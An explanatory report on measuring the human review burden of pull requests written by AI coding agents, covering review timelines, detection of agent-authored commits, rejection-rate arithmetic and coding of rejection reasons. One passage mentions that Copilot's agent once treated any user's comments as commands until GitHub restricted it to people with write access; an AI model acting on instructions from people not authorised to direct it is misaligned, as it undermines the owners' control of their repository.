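# Measuring the Human Review Burden of AI-Generated Code Changes

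## How a code change is proposed, reviewed and recorded

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before the change takes effect. A team keeps its program in a repository, a shared store of the code and its history. A developer saves edits as commits, each with a short message, and submits them together as a pull request. Colleagues read it, ask for corrections, and then either merge it into the shared code or close it. Engineers at Meta call a pull request a diff, and they say "land" for merge and "abandon" for close.

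Coding agents now write many of these pull requests. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools. A surrounding program sends the model the task, and the model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file, edit it or run the tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies that the task is done. People still have to check the resulting changes. At Meta, the number of diffs per developer rose 51% in a year, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*).

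### One pull request, from instruction to merge

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, give an ordinary example with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer asks it to refactor some code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does, to make it easier to read and reduce its branching paths. Claude Code reads the files, moves pieces of the code into helper functions and rewrites the source file. Before anything is public, the developer can read the edits, run the program, discard the result or ask for another attempt. Claude Code can then open the pull request and write its description, including the phrase "Generated with Claude Code".

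Other agents may open a pull request before their user has seen the changes. GitHub's Copilot coding agent, for example, opens a pull request, adds its changes and then requests a review. It has its own cloud environment, where it can run the project's tests and a linter (a program that flags style errors and likely mistakes) before it uploads its commits, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). Robbes and colleagues observe that users of Codex, OpenAI's agent, tend to iterate in private before a pull request appears, while Copilot users iterate in the pull request's comments.

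Opening a pull request normally starts the project's automated tests on a server. For Copilot's pull requests, the workflows that run these tests wait by default until a person clicks a button to approve them, because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes this rule, which a team can turn off.

A reviewer then reads the changed lines and submits a review, choosing to comment, approve, or request changes, the options listed in GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. If Copilot wrote the change, the reviewer can request a revision by mentioning @copilot in a comment, or make corrections by hand. Copilot acts only on comments from people with write access to the repository. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025) announced this restriction after users complained that the agent treated their notes as commands. Copilot asks the user who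 assigned the task to review the result. That user may approve it, but if the repository requires approvals, theirs does not count and someone else must approve it.

After one or more such rounds, the pull request is either merged or closed. Watanabe and colleagues show one pull request where developers added several commits of their own on top of the agent's work. In another, a reviewer found a fault, the author replied that the change could not be used at all, and the pull request was closed without merging. A merged change can also be undone later with a revert.

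### What the record holds and what it leaves out

GitHub keeps a timeline for every pull request. Each entry has an actor, an event type and a time to the second, as documented in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for timeline events*. Phabricator, Meta's review tool, also stores author and reviewer actions, with timestamps for the main events. For the refactoring job above, the full record would include the agent's commits, the opening of the pull request, the request for review, the test results, each submitted review and comment, any further commits, and the merge or closure.

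Researchers measure durations by subtracting one of these timestamps from another. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of each of 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company into three periods. Coding time runs from the first commit to the opening of the pull request. Pickup time runs from the opening to the first human review. Review lead runs from that review to the merge or closure.

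The timeline doesn't record much of the human work of reviewing. A reviewer who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and writes nothing leaves no entry. If the same reviewer clicks "approve", the entry looks the same as that of a colleague who approved without reading. Trying out the code on one's own machine or asking a question in person also leaves no entry. GitHub tells new reviewers that draft comments are visible only to their writer until the review is submitted, so everyone else sees an hour of note-taking as a single event.

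When an agent writes the change, the record has further gaps. Robbes and colleagues point out that the original instruction is usually missing, unless someone assigned the agent a written issue, and that readers cannot tell from the commits how closely a developer supervised the work. Codex keeps detailed logs and links to them from its pull requests, but outsiders cannot open the links.

Whether a review count includes the user's own check can depend on the agent. With Claude Code, the developer can check the code on their own machine before a pull request exists, leaving no record. With Copilot, the same person may read the same code in an open pull request that Copilot's account submitted, and a count of reviews by people other than the author will include that check. Measured human review can therefore differ between two agents even when their users did the same amount of checking.

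### Identifying agent-authored changes

The simplest way to find agents' work is to search for their GitHub accounts, since Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules each commit under their own. But developers also submit agent-written code under their own accounts, as *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) notes, and the search misses that code. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, combined several methods on a snapshot from October 2025 and found 850,157 Claude Code commits. A search for the agent's account alone found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

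Most of the remainder came from markers in the text. The usual one is a "Co-authored-by" line at the end of a commit message, which GitHub uses to credit a second author. Agents capitalize this line differently, so the search in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) ignores case. Watanabe and colleagues searched pull-request descriptions for the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". Some agents also put their name in the branch, the separate line of work that holds the change. Text searches can also produce false matches, because one agent sometimes quotes another's signature. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) therefore combines text signatures with accounts that only a vendor controls.

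Markers are optional. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace the attribution with any text, Cursor lets them turn it off, and the default for crediting Copilot in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor changed in three consecutive releases. They also cite a check of AIDev, a public dataset of agent-authored pull requests used in several studies, which found explicit agent identifiers in 5.0% of 6,618 pull requests from its human comparison group. Khosravani and Mockus calculate that a count based on pull requests misses 79% of the Claude Code adopters visible in commits, while a count based on commits misses essentially all Codex adopters.

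Horikawa and colleagues used 7.8 million commits to test whether software could recognise agents' work once the markers are gone. Their best detector ranked a random agent commit above a random human one about 86% of the time. But only about one in seventeen commits was an agent's, so just a third of those it flagged carried an agent's signature. Some of the others may have been unsigned agent work, but nobody can verify this. Most of the signal came from the length of the message and the size of the change, with less from the code itself. The researchers also describe a pull request, with 8,770 added lines across 95 files, that a maintainer closed as probably AI-generated. The contributor replied that AI tools had only done autocompletion, and the evidence does not settle who was right.

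Companies have two further sources that outsiders lack. One is a label on the pull request. The company in the study by He and colleagues marks pull requests that it attributes to AI as "created-by-ai", but the researchers could not observe how the label gets attached, and some kinds of change may be more likely to receive it than others. The other source is the usage log of the AI tools, which records who used a tool, in which month and how heavily. The log does not identify which pull requests the tool wrote, and it omits any tool that keeps no log. The two sources disagreed for many developers in the study. Of 113 developers who never used AI according to the logs, 36 had submitted at least one pull request with the AI label. Of 451 who did use it, 87 had a labelled pull request from before their first logged month.

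In most comparisons, the "human" group includes some unsigned agent work. If that work resembles signed agent work, including it makes human and agent work look more alike than they are. If developers who remove signatures check their code either more or less carefully than those who keep them, the comparison could overstate or understate the difference.

### Separating people from bots

The same care applies to reviewers, since software creates many of the entries in a review record. At the company that He and colleagues studied, bots made about 38% of the review records and about half of the comment events. Some of these bots were AI reviewers, while others reported test coverage, announced deployments or enforced company policy.

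Leaving bots in the data would distort the time measurements in particular. A bot often responds within seconds of a change being opened. If that response counts as the first review, pickup time drops to a few seconds and the entire wait for a human reviewer is counted as part of the review span. He and colleagues therefore start the review span at the first review or comment from a human other than the author. They identified bots first by names and email addresses, such as those ending in "[bot]" or containing "noreply", and then by behaviour, such as many events with templated or empty text. They settled borderline cases by hand, such as people who had summoned a review bot by mentioning it.

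### Separating waiting, working and results

"Review burden" can mean several things, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose a pull request opens at 9:00 on Monday. On Wednesday afternoon the reviewer reads it for six minutes and at 15:06 asks for a missing test, which the agent adds a few minutes later. On Thursday morning the reviewer reads the test for four minutes, approves the change and merges it at 9:00. The pickup time, from opening to the reviewer's first comment, was 54 hours and 6 minutes. The review span, from that comment to the merge, was 17 hours and 54 minutes. The change took three days in total, and the review effort was ten minutes, about 0.2% of the elapsed time.

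Suppose another reviewer opens a pull request the moment it arrives, studies it for three hours, approves it without comment and merges it. The timestamps give a pickup time of three hours and a review span of almost nothing. This review took less elapsed time than the earlier one but eighteen times the work. The names of published measures do not always make clear whether they refer to elapsed time or work. At Meta, "diff review wall time" covers both the wait for review and the review itself, so it can fall without anyone working less.

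The rejection rate is the share of submitted pull requests that close without merging. A pull request that a maintainer closes in seconds affects this rate as much as one closed after a week of argument. Reviewer load is the number of pull requests per active reviewer in a given period, regardless of their difficulty.

Depth of review is usually measured by what people wrote down. Human review coverage is the share of pull requests with at least one recorded review by a person other than the author. A review with a written comment counts as substantive, and an approval without one is a silent approval. These measures are proxies for attention and can fail, as the example of the three-hour reader above shows.

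The benefit of a review is the problems it prevents. A ten-minute review that catches a fault in a payment system is worth more than a three-hour review that finds nothing. But the record contains only what happened with the review in place, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it from signs such as reverts or from comparisons between groups.

### Difference-in-differences

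Studies in this field often use a comparison called difference-in-differences. Suppose a team starts using a coding agent and its average review span rises from 20 hours to 32, while a second team without the agent goes from 15 hours to 19 over the same months. The first team's average rose by 12 hours and the second's by 4, so the estimated effect of the agent is the remaining 8 hours. Comparing the first team before and after adoption would have given 12 hours, and comparing the two teams after adoption would have given 13. The estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first team's review span would also have risen by 4 hours without the agent. This is more believable if the two teams' review spans moved similarly before adoption, but that similarity can't rule out other changes at the time of adoption, such as the first team losing its best reviewer that month.

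He et al. apply the method to individual developers, who started using AI tools in different months. An undetected AI user in the comparison group raises the figure that the method subtracts, which lowers the estimated effect. When the researchers used the "created-by-ai" label as well as the usage logs to identify AI use, their baseline estimate of the increase in a developer's monthly pull requests rose from about 42% to about 51%. Adams et al. use a looser version of this comparison at Meta. They do not publish the full model, and they present its results as observational estimates.

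## Measuring the share of changes that are rejected

Suppose an agent submits 100 pull requests, and 30 days later the project's maintainers have merged 60, closed 20 without merging them, and left 20 open. The rejection rate after 30 days is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Many studies leave out the open pull requests and divide by the 80 that have a decision, which gives 25%. If the maintainers later close the 20 still open without merging them, the rate will reach 40%.

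With M merged, C closed and O open pull requests, the three figures are C / (M + C + O), C / (M + C) and (C + O) / (M + C + O). Acceptance rates are ambiguous in the same way. In this example, the acceptance rate is 60% of submitted pull requests or 75% of decided ones. Subtracting an acceptance rate from 100% gives a rejection rate only if the denominator contains no open pull requests. Otherwise, the result counts every open pull request as rejected.

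### Open pull requests and follow-up time

The choice of denominator can change which of two agents looks worse. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced the first version of the AIDev dataset, collected up to 22 June 2025. They analysed 7,122 of its agent-authored pull requests, from 856 repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). Maintainers had merged 38.2% of Copilot's pull requests and rejected 32.1%, and the other 29.7% were presumably still open. They had merged 48.9% of the pull requests from Cognition's agent Devin and rejected 48.4%, leaving under 3%.

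Copilot had both a lower acceptance rate and a lower rejection rate than Devin. Among decided pull requests, the rejection rates were fairly close, at 45.7% for Copilot and 49.7% for Devin. If maintainers had rejected all of Copilot's undecided pull requests, its rejection rate would have been 61.8%.

Copilot probably had so many undecided pull requests because it was new. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, date the first Copilot pull requests in their AIDev sample to 19 May 2025, about five weeks before Li and colleagues stopped collecting data. The first Devin pull requests in the sample date from December 2024.

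A fixed follow-up period removes this difference in age. The researcher chooses a period, say 30 days, keeps only pull requests opened at least 30 days before data collection, and records each one's status on its thirtieth day. The researcher ignores anything that happens later.

Excluding open pull requests is a weaker remedy, because merges and rejections can take different amounts of time. In Li and colleagues' data, the median merged Devin pull request took 2.2 hours from opening to merge, while the median rejected one took 93.9 hours to close. Copilot showed the opposite pattern, with medians of 17.2 hours for merges and 4.6 hours for rejections. An early count of decided pull requests would therefore tend to understate Devin's rejection rate and overstate Copilot's.

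Researchers who want to include pull requests with less than 30 days of history can use survival analysis, a set of methods that medical statisticians developed for patients whose outcome is not yet known. The analysis must treat merging and closing as competing outcomes, meaning that once one has happened, the other no longer can.

Suppose maintainers merge 60 of the 100 pull requests on day 1 and close 20 on day 10. An analyst interested only in rejections might treat the merged pull requests as lost to follow-up, the way a medical study treats patients who move away. The analyst would then count 20 closures among the 40 pull requests remaining on day 10 and report a rejection rate of 50%. That would be the rate if the 60 merged pull requests were still awaiting a decision and faced the same risk of rejection as the rest, but they have already been accepted.

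The correct calculation multiplies the 50% by the share of all pull requests still undecided just before day 10, which was 40%. The result is 20%, the same as the direct count. When closures happen on many days, the analyst repeats this multiplication for each day and adds up the results. This total is called the cumulative incidence. The cumulative incidence of rejection, the cumulative incidence of merging, and the share still open always add up to 100%.

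### What counts as a rejection

GitHub marks a pull request as closed without merging whether a maintainer refused it or nobody meant to merge it. Among 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests, Watanabe and colleagues found five whose authors had opened them only to run the project's automated checks. Abandoned experiments get the same status. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of an agent's mistakes. One analysis cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) attributed only 35.7% of rejected agent-authored pull requests to a clear failure by the agent.

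Duplicate pull requests can push the rate up further. Suppose a developer gives the same bug to three agents, merges the best of their three pull requests and closes the other two. The closed pull requests count as rejections, so the rejection rate is 67% per pull request, but it is zero per task because the developer got a working fix for the bug.

A resubmitted change causes a similar problem. One maintainer in Watanabe and colleagues' sample closed a large pull request in favour of smaller, more focused ones. If three smaller pull requests replace it and all merge, the record shows one rejection in four, even if every line of the original work reached the shared code. A change also counts as rejected when a maintainer copies it into the program by hand and then closes the pull request. To correct for this, a researcher has to link each closed pull request to its replacement, which usually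 means reading the discussion.

Other cases make the agent look better than it is. A pull request counts as accepted even if a person rewrites nearly all of the agent's code before merging it, or if someone reverts it a week after the merge. It is cleaner to report reverts as a separate rate, with its own follow-up period. Counting them as rejections would make the rejection rate for a given month keep rising for as long as people kept finding faults.

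GitHub's own pull request status is probably still the best basis for the main rejection rate, since anyone can check it without judging people's motives. Researchers can report the number of test-only, duplicate and resubmitted pull requests next to it, so that readers can see how much these affect the rate.

### Rejection and revision in Claude Code's pull requests

Watanabe and colleagues measured the rejection of agent-authored pull requests against an unusually close human comparison group. They searched repositories with at least 10 stars for pull requests that had Claude Code's signature and were opened between 24 February 2025, the day Anthropic released the tool, and 30 April 2025. They found 797 and dropped 54 that were still open. They looked for an equal number of pull requests that the same developers had submitted to the same repositories without Claude Code, and dropped another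 176 agent-authored pull requests for which they could not find enough matches. This left 567 agent-authored and 567 human pull requests in 157 repositories.

Maintainers merged 475 of Claude Code's pull requests (83.8%) and 516 of the human ones (91.0%). They rejected 16.2% of Claude Code's decided pull requests and 9.0% of the human ones. The rejection rate was therefore nearly twice as high for Claude Code, although the acceptance rates look close.

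The same developers appear in both groups, so the gap can't come from Claude Code's users being less skilled or less trusted. It could still come from the kind of work they gave Claude Code. In samples of the merged pull requests, 18.8% of Claude Code's involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and 39.9% served several purposes, compared with 12.2%. The median Claude Code pull request also added 48 lines, compared with 24 for the median human one.

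Some of the human pull requests also had up to a year longer to reach a decision, because the researchers went back as far as April 2024 to find enough matches. If rejections in these projects tended to come later than merges, then leaving out the 54 open pull requests removed some future rejections of Claude Code's work, and the real gap was somewhat wider.

A pull request that is eventually merged can still require a lot of work, because the author or a reviewer may have to revise it first. A second useful measure is therefore the share of merged pull requests that went in without revision. Watanabe and colleagues counted a pull request as unrevised if it contained a single commit. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's (261 of 475) and 58.5% of the human ones (302 of 516) were unrevised, a difference that could be due to chance. Of all 567 decided pull requests in each group,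 including those rejected, 46.0% of Claude Code's and 53.3% of the human ones merged without revision.

The revisions were often large. In the median revised Claude Code pull request, the later commits changed 94% as many lines as the original submission, compared with 121% for human pull requests. Nearly half of the revised Claude Code pull requests (102 of 214) received at least one bug fix before merging. Not all of this work was human, since Claude was credited as a co-author of revision commits in 88 of the 214.

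Counting commits is also a rough way to detect revision. A developer can replace the original commit with a corrected one, so a revised pull request may still show only one commit. A pull request can also count as revised when no reviewer asked for anything, because the developer added a second commit before anyone else had looked. Counting commits works especially badly for Copilot, which opens its pull request before adding its changes, so its ordinary work would look like revision. A better way to compare agents would be to save the code when the agent requests a review and check it against the code that merges.

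### How the mix of tasks can reverse a ranking

Maintainers accept some kinds of change more readily than others. In the sample of Pinna and colleagues, they merged 82.1% of agents' documentation changes, 66.1% of new features and 55.4% of performance improvements. An agent that mostly writes documentation will therefore tend to have a good overall rate, whatever the quality of its code. Suppose two agents have these results:

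| | Documentation merged | Features merged | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 86 of 100 (86%) |
| Agent B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 48 of 80 (60%) | 67 of 100 (67%) |

Agent B does better than agent A on both documentation and features, yet its overall rate is 19 points lower because 80 of its 100 changes are features, while 90 of agent A's are documentation. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Comparing the agents within each kind of task avoids the problem, as does calculating what each would score on the same mix. With an even split of documentation and features, agent A would score 70% and agent B 77.5%.

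Real agents do receive different work than people. Li and colleagues classified 21.3% of Codex's pull requests as documentation, compared with 7.8% of people's. They classified 42.2% of Copilot's as bug fixes, compared with 26.9% of people's. Agents also did best relative to people on documentation. Maintainers accepted 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 85.7% of Claude Code's, compared with 76.5% of people's.

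Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers merged 77.9% of Codex's pull requests overall and 61.6% of Devin's, but Devin was ahead on tests, with 64.7% against 59.6%. Differences in the mix of tasks don't explain most of the overall gap, because on bug fixes alone Codex reached 83.0% and Devin 45.6%.

The researchers ran 64 comparisons between pairs of agents on the same kind of task. Only six of the differences, five of them in bug fixes, passed their strict threshold for statistical significance. Even these six may be less certain than they appear, because the test assumes that pull requests are independent. If one repository rejects 200 pull requests as a matter of policy, the test counts them as 200 separate pieces of evidence.

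### Rates by agent in the AIDev dataset

Most published comparisons between agents use the AIDev dataset. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes its later version, which contains 932,791 pull requests, collected up to 1 August 2025, by Codex, Devin, Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Many studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, for which the dataset also includes reviews, comments and timelines. A language model classified each pull request by type of task.

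Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, extended the AIDev data for 489 Python repositories to 20 November 2025. Maintainers had rejected 2,135 (22.6%) of the 9,428 agent-authored pull requests with a decision. The table below gives rejection rates from this and two other studies, calculated from their published counts and percentages.

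| Agent | Li and colleagues (2025), share of submitted | Li and colleagues (2025), share of decided | Pinna and colleagues, share of decided | Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21.3% | 24.6% | 22.1% | 10.0% |
| Claude Code | 32.7% | 38.4% | 28.1% | 24.2% |
| Cursor | 21.5% | 29.5% | 25.5% | 46.2% |
| Copilot | 32.1% | 45.7% | 32.0% | 30.6% |
| Devin | 48.4% | 49.7% | 38.4% | 62.2% |

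Codex has the lowest rejection rate in every column, but the other agents' results vary widely. Devin's rate is 38% in one study and 62% in another, and Cursor's rank ranges from second best to second worst. The results vary partly because a few repositories can dominate a sample. The 1,355 Devin pull requests in the Python data come from 50 repositories, so one busy project's policy could shift the result. The Claude Code samples are all small, with 101 to 219 pull requests each.

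The studies also filter their data differently. Pinna and colleagues kept only pull requests that had a review or comment from someone other than the account that opened them. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that 39.7% of pull requests in the curated subset meet this condition. Codex opens pull requests through the account of the developer who launched it, so the filter removes any that the developer merges without a review or comment from someone else. This may be why Codex's rejection rate is twice as high in this sample as in the Python data, which has no such filter. Copilot and Devin open pull requests through their own accounts, so a comment from the person who launched them is enough to keep a pull request in the sample.

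*A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports a 45% acceptance rate for Copilot, while Pinna and colleagues, who kept only closed pull requests, report 68.0%. Open pull requests could explain part of this gap if the evaluation counted them in its denominator.

All of these figures describe agents as they worked in 2025, and their developers have released many new versions since. It is unclear from the data whether rates were improving even then. Pinna and colleagues estimate that Devin's acceptance rate rose by about 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, but they saw no consistent trend for the other four agents. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues divided each repository's period of agent use into four equal parts and found that merge rates stayed fairly stable across them.

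### Why studies disagree about agents and people

Li and colleagues (2025) found that maintainers merged 76.8% of human pull requests, a higher share than for any of the five agents in their data. Other studies have found that agents do better than people, a conflict that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (October 2026), one of the newest and largest comparisons, found that maintainers merged agent-authored pull requests less often than human ones when the agent's part was disclosed, and more often when it was not. The study covers infrastructure code, the files that software uses to set up servers and cloud services automatically. Maintainers merged 78.9% of 199,343 human pull requests and 76.3% of 10,779 disclosed agent ones. They merged 87.4% of 27,842 undisclosed,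 or "silent", agent ones, 8.5 percentage points above the human rate.

But when the study compares pull requests within the same repository, the merge rate is 4.0 points lower for silent agents than for people, and 10.4 points lower for disclosed agents. This is Simpson's paradox again, with repositories in place of tasks. Silent agent work must be concentrated in repositories that merge most of what they receive, whoever wrote it. The pooled rate is the right one for estimating how much agent-authored infrastructure code gets merged. The comparison within repositories is much better for judging whether a given project is more likely to reject an agent's change than a person's.

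Agents and people may face different obstacles even within the same repository. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compares 1,059 agent-authored and 953 human pull requests that aim to make programs faster, all from the same repositories. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' pull requests and 53% of the people's. Among approved pull requests, the merge rates were nearly equal, at 95% for agents and 96% for people.

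Many human pull requests never needed an approval, because developers with the right permissions can merge their own work. At Airbyte, a data-integration project, other people approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, yet 152 were merged, 136 of them by their own author without approval. Other people approved 72 of 169 agent-authored pull requests, a far higher share, but only 71 were merged. The merge rates at Airbyte are therefore 94% for people and 42% for agents, but much of this gap reflects who has permission to merge. Across all the repositories in the study, the difference between agents (39%) and people (35%) is no longer statistically significant when only merges by someone other than the author are counted.

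This may also explain some of the differences between agents. For each review comment on agent-authored pull requests, Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, recorded whether the account that opened the pull request belonged to an insider, meaning an owner, member or collaborator of the repository. Insider accounts had opened the pull request for 51% of the comments on Cursor's pull requests, 43% on Claude Code's and 38% on Codex's, but only 7% on Devin's and 1% on Copilot's. Devin and Copilot also had the highest rejection rates among decided pull requests, both in Li and colleagues' data and in Pinna and colleagues'. Their pull requests usually come from an account without insider status, even when an insider requested the work.

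In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) searched AIDev's human comparison group for bot accounts and AI-related keywords, checked the matches by hand and removed 1,044 pull requests, about 16% of the group. Conventional bots, such as those that update a program's dependencies, tend to have lower acceptance rates than people, so leaving them in would understate people's acceptance rate and the gap between people and agents.

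On balance, the comparisons that control for the most factors show higher acceptance rates for people's changes than for agents'. Claude Code's pull requests were accepted less often than pull requests from the same developers in the same projects, and agents' infrastructure changes were accepted less often than people's in the same repository. In both cases, developers chose which work to give to an agent, so the size of the gap depends on that choice as well as on code quality.

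### What a low rejection rate can mean

The rejection rate can vary even when the quality of the agent's changes does not. Suppose an agent writes 100 changes, of which 70 are sound and 30 are faulty. If the user submits all of them and the reviewer catches every fault, the rejection rate is 30%. If the user first tests the changes and discards 25 of the faulty ones, the reviewer rejects 5 of 75, or 6.7%. If the user submits all 100 but the reviewer overlooks 25 of the faulty ones, the rate is 5%, and those 25 changes enter the shared code.

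Codex's low rates could have any of these explanations. Its users tend to iterate in private, as Robbes and colleagues observed, so many failed attempts may never become pull requests, whereas Copilot's are publicly visible. In Li and colleagues' data, the median merged Codex pull request was merged 18 minutes after it opened, compared with 3.9 hours for pull requests by people. The user could have already checked the code, or nobody could have checked it. Duma and colleagues found no recorded review for 61% of the agent-authored pull requests in AIDev's curated subset, and for those the rejection rate doesn't show how a reviewer would have judged the code.

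To tell these explanations apart, a team would need to know how many changes its developers discarded before submission and how the merged ones turned out later. Outsiders can usually study only the merged ones. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared how often 2,275 merged agent-authored pull requests and the same number of merged human ones contained commits that introduced bugs. The agents' pull requests contained such commits about as often as the human ones or less, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. This is some evidence that lenient review doesn't account for all of the agents' acceptances, although such data include a bug only after somebody has found and fixed it.

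## Why reviewers reject agents' changes

A maintainer can close a pull request on GitHub without giving a reason. Researchers then have to infer the reason from the discussion, the test results and the change itself, and their answers depend heavily on their methods.

### How researchers assign a reason

Most studies label the reasons for rejection by hand. Two researchers each read a first batch of rejected pull requests and write a short label for the main reason each was rejected. They then compare labels, combine similar ones into a list of categories and apply the list to the rest of the sample. This is slow work. For *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), Alam, Mondal and Roy spent about 100 person-hours on 326 rejected bug fixes, or about 18 minutes each, and arrived at 12 reasons.

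Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa to check that the labels don't depend on who did the reading. Kappa compares the annotators' agreement with what chance would produce. If p is the share of cases on which they agree and c is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − c) / (1 − c). It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) report a kappa of 0.605 for 306 rejected fixes. Their two annotators disagreed on 93 of them, so p was 69.6%, which implies a c of about 23%. A third researcher then examined the 93 disputed cases.

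Kappa tends to rise after annotators talk. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026), two annotators started with a kappa of 0.55 on 50 pull requests. They discussed their disagreements, revised the categories, labelled 50 more and reached 0.91 across all 100, including the 50 they had already discussed. Each then labelled another 250 alone, so most of the sample was labelled by only one person.

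Annotators can also start from an existing list of reasons. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) did this for 219 rejected security changes and reports a kappa of 0.94. The researchers still had to add two categories to the list, one for code style and one for failed or insufficient tests.

A high kappa shows that two annotators read the evidence the same way, but both may have missed the maintainer's real reason for rejecting the change. Suppose a change fails its tests, nobody repairs it, and a bot closes the pull request after a week without activity. One research team's rules may count this as a test failure and another's as inactivity. Both teams can have excellent agreement among their own annotators and still publish different results.

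Some researchers use a language model to assign the labels, which lets them label much larger samples. The model's labels need to be checked against people's. In a review of the research, Farrag reports that agreement between models and people varies strongly across software engineering tasks. One proposed test of whether a model can replace human annotators requires at least three human annotators for comparison. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) used a model to sort review comments by topic but had only one human annotator.

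### Pull requests closed without explanation

Many rejected pull requests have no clear reason for rejection to annotate. Abujadallah and colleagues found none for 151 of their 306 (49.3%). *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) reports a share of 67.9% in a sample of 654 rejected pull requests by agents and people, ranging from 49.5% to 82.6% across groups.

Researchers have treated these cases in at least three ways. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) puts them in an "unknown" category and recommends reporting them separately or excluding them when evaluating agents. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* uses simple rules to filter them out of the sample. Ehsani and colleagues treat the silence as a finding in its own right. Their category "abandoned/not reviewed" covers pull requests that closed with no meaningful human interaction and, at most, some bot activity.

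The share of rejections attributed to agent failures depends on how the unexplained rejections are counted. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* covers 353 rejected pull requests. The annotators attributed 126 to a visible failure by the agent and 110 to causes in the workflow around it, and could not identify a cause for the other 117. Agent failures are therefore 35.7% of all the rejections but 53.4% of the explained ones. If every unexplained rejection was an agent failure, they would be 68.8% of all the rejections.

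The 53.4% figure is a good estimate only if unexplained rejections resemble explained ones, and they probably don't. A developer who launched an agent, disliked the result and closed the pull request has nobody to explain the decision to, while a maintainer rejecting a stranger's work has more reason to explain why.

The reasons for rejection also differ between agents. In the same sample, the annotators attributed 47.8% of Codex's rejections to agent failure and 16.8% to the workflow, compared with 24.2% and 45.1% for Devin. A sample with more Devin pull requests will therefore tend to have a smaller share of rejections attributed to agent failure.

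### Abandonment, duplicates or faulty code

Ehsani and colleagues drew 600 rejected pull requests from AIDev's curated subset, split evenly among the five agents, and could still open 562 of them. The largest category was abandonment (228, or 41%), followed by duplicates (142, or 25%) and failed builds or tests (99, or 18%). The annotators blamed an incorrect implementation for only 19 and an incomplete one for 15. Maintainers had explicitly turned down 24 as unwanted.

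Because the sample is spread evenly across agents, these shares don't describe the typical rejected pull request in AIDev. Claude Code wrote about 2% of the subset's unmerged pull requests but roughly a fifth of those in the sample.

In *Coding Agents in the Wild*, Hindi, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite. According to Farrag's summary, they classified rejections with a language model and found that the main reason was functional failure, meaning code that doesn't do what it should. But this result covers rejected pull requests with review comments, and they also found that most rejected pull requests closed without an inline comment (a comment attached to a line of code).

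This difference in selection could explain most of the conflict. Abandoned pull requests have no human discussion, so they drop out of any analysis of review comments. Many duplicates probably drop out too, because a maintainer can close one with a general remark such as "superseded by" and the number of the other pull request. Removing both groups from Ehsani and colleagues' sample leaves 192 pull requests, of which 133 (69%) failed because of their code. Those 133 are only 24% of the full sample.

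Reviewers' comments may also be misleading about why a change failed. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* compares comments on 483 rejected and 2,035 accepted pull requests and finds that features and functional correctness are the main topic of inline comments in both groups. Topics that are more common in rejected pull requests are better clues. For example, security concerns came up in 5.6% of the rejected pull requests and 3.1% of the accepted ones.

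Abujadallah and colleagues studied only bug fixes, on the grounds that people are more likely to reject a fix for technical reasons than out of preference. They drew their 306 from the rejected fixes by Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code in the same AIDev subset. Even here the largest explained group had little to do with the code. They sorted 14 reasons into four categories:

- **Relevance (76 pull requests).** Automatic closure after a period of inactivity accounts for 53 of these, and replacement by another pull request or a better alternative for 18.
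- **Implementation (31).** The fix was incorrect or incomplete, misread the requirements, took an approach the developers didn't want, or went to the wrong repository.
- **Provider (26).** The agent crashed, became unreachable, produced faulty output or reached a usage limit.
- **Technical (22).** All but one of these failed the project's automated build or tests.

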